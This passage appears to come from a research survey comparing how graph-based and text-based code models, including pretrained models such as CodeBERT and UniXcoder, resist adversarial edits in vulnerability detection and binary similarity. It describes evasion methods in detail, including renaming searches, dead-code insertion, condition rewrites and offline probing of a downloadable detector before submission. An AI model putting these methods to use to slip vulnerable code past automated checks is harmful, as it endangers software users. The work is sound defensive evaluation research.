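The attacker's search has to run through the whole defence, including the normaliser, the filter or the vote. For a normaliser, the attacker can discard any edit that leaves the normal form unchanged. For a retrained model, the attacker should generate new examples, and GraphCodeAttack should mine its patterns again from the retrained model's outputs. For ENBECOME, the attacker should judge each new name by the share of votes it changes over many copies, much as attacks on image models average gradients over random draws.

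A stated search budget makes results comparable, but it matters whether the budget is in seconds or candidates. At ENBECOME's speed of about two seconds per function, testing 2,000 candidate names would take over an hour, while GraphCodeAttack's 100-second limit would allow only about 50. Under a time limit, a slow defence looks robust because the attacker gets fewer tries. Testers should therefore count candidates and report how attack success grows with their number. A single figure from a short search can mislead, as Bielik and Vechev's longer search on their graph transformer showed.

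Evaluations should also report results separately for each family of edits. Suppose three families fool a detector on 5%, 5% and 40% of functions. The average is about 17%, but an attacker who can choose the family succeeds on at least 40% of functions.

The test should cover errors in both directions. *Fool Me If You Can* does this for models that compare compiled functions, using 9,565 variants of 620 programs made with eight kinds of transformation. It looked for edits that make similar functions seem different and edits that make different functions seem alike. A test of a vulnerability detector should likewise attack both safe and vulnerable functions, and include repaired versions of the vulnerable ones.

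### Attackers also have limits

Defenders can object that few real attackers have the access this test assumes. Someone who submits a change to a public repository may see only whether the check passed, and fifty failed submissions would attract attention. Keeping the filter secret may also help in practice, though it is not evidence that the model itself is robust.

An attacker could attack an imitation model instead, as Yefet and colleagues suggest, but their adversarial examples rarely carried over between models. A model trained to imitate the target might behave more like it than GNN-FiLM behaves like the GGNN. A simpler route may be available if the project uses a detector that anyone can download, because the attacker can then run it privately as often as needed and submit only the version that passes. This removes the limit on tries and any secrecy about the defence.

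An experiment could settle this by attacking one defended detector with four levels of access and the same number of candidates at each level. The first attacker would see only the detector's verdicts, and the second would also train an imitation model. The third would have the detector's weights but not the defence, as in Yefet and colleagues' test of their filter, and the fourth would have full access to both. If the fourth attacker did only slightly better than the first, the existing results would be a fair guide to practice. A large gap would mean that much of the measured robustness depends on secrecy, which an open-source project can't rely on if its build scripts are public.

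## Does a graph input make a code model easier or harder to defend?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector is safer when it takes a program as a graph or as text. Those who favour graphs argue that a graph records what a program does and leaves out much of how its author wrote it, so superficial edits matter less. Others argue that a graph gives attackers a structure to break, because rewriting one condition can move many edges at once.

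One certain advantage of graph input is that edits to white space and comments can't reach the model, because the parser discards both before it builds the graph. Text models read them unless the defender strips them out first. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), the performance of PDBERT, a text model, fell by about 6.9% when the test functions had no line breaks. One of Sun and colleagues' attacks on Llama 3.1 8B hid text in disabled preprocessor blocks, which a syntax tree normally omits.

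Many text models also read only the first part of a long function, often 512 tokens. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* compared 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and found that in 27% of the pairs, the code within the model's input limit was identical. An attacker could exploit this limit by placing enough harmless code ahead of the bug. A GNN can process the whole function, although a fixed number of message-passing steps limits how far information travels within it.

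### Three models on one task

Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, compared a GGNN with code2vec and code2seq, which read paths through the syntax tree. All three models had to predict the names of the same Java methods. Rabin and colleagues created 2.8 million altered methods using six semantics-preserving edits, then counted how often each model's answer changed, whether or not the original answer was right. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over three datasets:

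| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 44.85 | 48.46 | 33.39 |
| Invert a true-or-false variable | 49.21 | 48.98 | 32.50 |
| Convert a loop | 52.25 | 44.01 | 33.22 |
| Swap two independent statements | 65.35 | 43.27 | 29.02 |
| Replace a `switch` with `if` statements | 38.42 | 32.78 | 44.82 |
| Insert an unused variable | 33.82 | 39.20 | 38.51 |

The GGNN was the most stable model for four of the six edits. Fewer than 5% of its correct answers became wrong, compared with 23% for code2vec and 20% for code2seq.

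Renaming more variables changed only slightly more of the GGNN's answers. In methods from the largest dataset with at least four variables, renaming a quarter of the variables changed 33.4% of its answers, and renaming three quarters changed 34.6%. For code2seq, the share rose from 43.2% to 58.8%.

The GGNN did worst on the edit that replaces a `switch`, which adds and removes many nodes. Rabin and colleagues suggest that the GGNN, with few message-passing steps, picks up irrelevant information from the new nodes and misses useful information elsewhere. Code2vec and code2seq can give the new paths less attention.

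Adding the unused variable may have hurt the GGNN more than the table suggests. This edit gives the fairest before-and-after comparison, because it applies once to almost every test method. On the largest dataset, the GGNN's F1, which gives credit for each correct part of a name, fell from 55.2 to 36.1. Code2seq fell only from 59.2 to 56.6, and code2vec from 37.7 to 36.3.

However, the GGNN still got about 23.5% of names exactly right. Only 36% of its answers changed, so to explain the drop in F1, those answers would have had to go from at least half right to almost entirely wrong. That is hard to believe, and the two F1 scores may come from different set-ups.

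Rabin and colleagues renamed variables to `var0`, `var1` and so on, and did not search for names that would fool a model. Their results therefore show how stable the models are under ordinary edits, and an attacker could do more damage.

### Why 58% against 6% is not a fair comparison

Yefet and colleagues did search for such names and found a much larger gap. When DAMP renamed one variable to cause any wrong answer, code2vec kept 6.0% of its correct answers, while the GGNN kept 57.99% and GNN-FiLM 83.55%. Randomly changing characters in the name, with the same number of tries, left both graph networks with about 96%, so the gradient search caused the damage.

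Yefet and colleagues offer three reasons for the gap. Code2vec is shallower than the GGNN, which passes messages through six layers, and GNN-FiLM, which uses ten. Code2vec also has about 350 million parameters, compared with 1.6 million for the GGNN and 11.5 million for GNN-FiLM, and they believe this makes it easier to attack. The third reason is that code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, while the graph networks fill in a missing variable from two to five candidates.

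The number of possible answers could account for much of the gap by itself. If an edit confused a model so badly that it guessed at random, it would still be right 20% to 50% of the time on variable misuse, but almost never on method names. The attack on the graph networks was also more restricted, because DAMP could rename only a variable that was neither the correct answer nor the attacker's target. These results therefore can't show that the graph input protected the models.

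Comparing the two graph networks is more informative because they had the same task and data. GNN-FiLM was more robust, even though DAMP ran for ten rounds against it and only three against the GGNN. Yefet and colleagues think this is mainly because GNN-FiLM computes each message from the nodes at both ends of an edge, so changing one of them has less effect. They also suspect that GNN-FiLM relies more on program structure and less on names than the GGNN does. If so, GNN-FiLM might be more vulnerable to structural edits, which DAMP does not make.

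Results on transformers suggest that adding a graph doesn't protect a model that still reads identifier names. In Han and colleagues' tests on defect detection, the renaming attack ALERT fooled GraphCodeBERT, which reads data flow as well as text, far more often than CodeBERT, which reads only text. Yang and colleagues (2022), who introduced ALERT in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, also found GraphCodeBERT easier to fool. Renaming leaves the data-flow edges unchanged, but the model still has to interpret the names they connect.

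### Structural edits against five detectors

The main evidence against graphs comes from Rath and colleagues, who attacked five vulnerability detectors with NATGVD. NATGVD's rules rewrite conditions, loops and assignments, which changes the graph's edges. The table shows evasion rates in percent. The last column covers all the rewrites they tried, including combinations of two rules.

| Detector | Input | Dataset | Reorder a comparison | Negate a condition | All rewrites |
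|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Graph | Devign | 1.88 | 16.56 | 33.33 |
| ReVeal | Graph | Devign | 46.63 | 49.15 | 53.04 |
| ReGVD | Graph with GraphCodeBERT vectors | Devign | 4.96 | 29.91 | 36.02 |
| UniXcoder | Text, with syntax trees in pretraining | Big-Vul | 2.70 | 8.19 | 13.48 |
| LineVul | Text | Big-Vul | 0 | 1.62 | 2.07 |

Rath and colleagues conclude that models without graphs may detect fewer vulnerabilities but better resist code rewriting. The evasion rates fit that conclusion, but every GNN in the table used the Devign dataset and both transformers used Big-Vul. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the dataset.

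The two datasets differ in ways that could affect how easily attacks succeed. About half of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable, against about 5% in Big-Vul. Detectors trained on Devign are right only about two thirds of the time, so many of their correct predictions probably have margins narrow enough for a small edit to reverse. *LLMxCPG* also notes that popular vulnerability datasets contain many duplicates. If LineVul's training data included near-copies of the test functions, the model might recognise them however an attacker rewrote a condition.

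Each detector was also tested only on the functions it had first flagged correctly, so the test sets differed. UniXcoder's rate corresponds to 24 of 178 functions. A detector that caught only the most obvious vulnerabilities could have a low evasion rate and still be a poor choice.

The gap between UniXcoder and LineVul mainly shows the effect of different pretraining, since UniXcoder's included syntax trees. The gap is still more meaningful because the two models share a dataset.

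The results also vary widely among the graph models. Reordering a comparison fooled ReVeal on 46.63% of functions and Devign on 1.88%, although both use gated networks on similar graphs and the same data. Rath and colleagues say the two models differ mainly in their last layers and training loss. These choices seem to matter at least as much as whether the model reads a graph.

Edits like these also affect transformers that read code as text. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* tested such models by applying four similar rules to 23,144 functions, one place at a time. Negating a condition lowered their performance by 15.8% on average, possibly because it moves related pieces of code further apart. Splitting a condition lowered it by only 1.3%.

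UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average in that study, but this figure and the 13.48% that Rath and colleagues found measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Suppose each of a function's ten rewritten versions has an independent 1% chance of fooling the detector. Accuracy on rewritten vulnerable functions would fall by about one percentage point, but an attacker who tried all ten versions would succeed on almost 10% of functions. When performance is averaged over safe and vulnerable functions, errors that the rewriting corrects can also offset new ones.

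### Six models of compiled code under the same edits

*Fool Me If You Can* provides the closest comparison of graph and sequence models under structural edits. The task is to decide whether two compiled functions do the same thing, for example to find a known vulnerable function inside a program. Two of the models, Genius and Gemini, are GNNs that read a control-flow graph, whose nodes are basic blocks (runs of instructions that execute from start to finish without a jump).

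The table shows recall, the share of matching pairs that each model recognised, before and after two kinds of edit. The first rewrites code in place, for example by swapping registers or replacing an instruction with an equivalent one. The second reorders the basic blocks in the file.

| Model | Type | Rewritten in place | Blocks reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | GNN | 0.943 → 0.564 | 0.952 → 0.907 |
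| Gemini | GNN | 0.886 → 0.554 | 0.905 → 0.857 |
| Asm2Vec | Instruction vectors and random walks | 0.819 → 0.733 | 0.698 → 0.687 |
| SAFE | Instruction vectors and attention | 0.782 → 0.509 | 0.762 → 0.695 |
| Trex | Transformer with execution traces | 0.905 → 0.831 | 0.897 → 0.861 |
| BinShot | Transformer | 0.953 → 0.271 | 0.972 → 0.036 |

Compiled without optimisation, `read_at` might have one block for the test, one that returns 0 and one that reads the buffer. A compiler can store the last two in either order and adjust the jumps without changing the control flow between the blocks. Genius and Gemini therefore receive almost the same graph either way. BinShot reads the instructions in file order and fails almost completely when the blocks are reordered.

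Control-flow flattening reverses this result. It places a function's blocks inside a loop with a `switch`, and a variable determines which block runs next. In a flattened `read_at`, the test no longer has an edge to the buffer read, because every block returns to the `switch`. Flattening lowered recall by 0.673 for Genius and 0.611 for Gemini, but by only 0.193 for Asm2Vec. BinShot was also relatively robust.

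Inserting useless code affected the GNNs more when it changed the structure of the graph. Instructions that cancel each other out, placed at the start of a function, barely affected the GNNs because they changed the content of one block but not the edges. Instructions placed behind a jump that always skips them did have an effect, because they added a block to the graph.

*Fool Me If You Can* concludes that robustness depends on a model's preprocessing, architecture and features. The results for the two transformers in the table support this. In-place rewriting lowered BinShot's recall by 0.682 but Trex's by only 0.074, probably because Trex also learns from execution traces.

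The study also searched for instructions that would make BinShot rate two different functions as similar. With at most 20 added instructions, the attack succeeded on 61% to 98% of pairs, depending on the target function. The same modified code rarely fooled Genius, but this is weak evidence about how robust GNNs are, because the search never targeted a GNN.

### Language models and hybrids

Hybrid models could in principle combine the strengths of both inputs, but there is little evidence on how well they withstand attacks. NATGVD evaded one kind of hybrid, ReGVD, which combines GraphCodeBERT's vectors with a GNN, on more than a third of functions.

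In *LLMxCPG*, one language model writes queries for a code property graph, the query results determine a slice of the program, and a second language model classifies that slice. Its test used four of the types of edit that Risse and Böhme defined. Removing comments had no effect because the slices contain none.

*LLMxCPG* describes the system's performance as robust, particularly on FormAI, a synthetic dataset of the kind it trained on. Recall on FormAI stayed at about 80% under every edit. On SVEN, a dataset of real code that the system had not trained on, inserting dead code raised accuracy from 60.2% to 62.2% but lowered recall from 95.3% to 62.8%. Renaming parameters lowered recall to 69.8%. Accuracy held up because the system also raised fewer false alarms, but the fall in recall still helps an attacker who wants a vulnerable function to pass.

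The experiment also bypassed the graph. The researchers edited the slices after the query had run, so dead code that slicing might have removed still reached the second model. The test also could not detect edits that make the query miss the vulnerability, although most of the system's ordinary errors occur at the query step. A fair test would edit the whole program and run both models again. It would also attack a version of the system without the graph, because the published figures do not show whether the graph helped.

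*SoK* (2025), a study of the security of AI tools for code, found that the robustness of transformers and large language models without a graph varied widely and was unrelated to their performance on unaltered code. Smaller transformers specialised for code outperformed large language models on unaltered functions. The tests of language models and hybrids in this section date from 2025, so they don't cover models released since.

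### What a controlled comparison would look like

In these results, an edit does little harm to a model whose input omits what the edit changes. Control-flow graphs leave out the order of blocks in a file, so reordering blocks barely affects them, whereas flattening replaces their edges. The designer's choice of edges also matters. Allamanis and colleagues include NextToken edges, which record the order of the text, so swapping two independent statements would change their graphs more than it would change graphs with only syntax and data-flow edges.

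A defender can also give a text model some of the graph's advantages by normalising the code. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* replaced variables, parameters and strings with numbered placeholders such as `VAR0`. This lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on vulnerable and safe functions, by only 1%. Numbering keeps the link between uses of the same variable, as data-flow edges do. Normalisation may therefore provide most of the graph's protection against superficial edits.

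Nearly all of these comparisons tested only undefended models, so they don't show which kind is easier to defend. The best evidence on that point is Bielik and Vechev's test on type prediction, where all models had the same data and faced the same kinds of edits. Without a defence, the two sequence models were about as robust as the three GNNs, and adversarial training didn't consistently help one kind more than the other. Graphs gave a clear advantage only once Bielik and Vechev added learned edge removal, which needs a graph.

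Vulnerability detection needs an equivalent test. The experimenter could build three detectors of similar size on one pretrained code model with fixed weights. The first would classify the text directly. The second would attach the model's vectors to the nodes of a program graph and train a GNN, as *PLMGH* does. The third would use the same GNN with the edges rewired at random, to separate the effect of the program's structure from that of a larger network.

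All three detectors would train on the same functions and be set to flag the same share of safe ones. The attacker would run a new search against each detector, with the same edits and the same number of candidates per function. The study would report results separately for renaming, dead code, reordering and changes to control flow. It would measure evasion rates on the functions that all three detectors caught before the attack, and also report the share of all vulnerable functions that each detector still caught afterwards. About 700 functions would usually be enough to distinguish an evasion rate of 10% from one of 15%.

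The experimenter would then repeat the attacks after normalising the code for all three detectors, after adversarial training on the same rewrites, and after removing edges for the GNN. If the text model matched the GNN once both read normalised code, the graph would mainly have served as preprocessing. If the GNN outperformed the text model only after edge removal, the case for a graph would depend on that defence. If the GNN still did worse on changes to control flow after adversarial training, a text model would be the better choice for a developer who expects such attacks.
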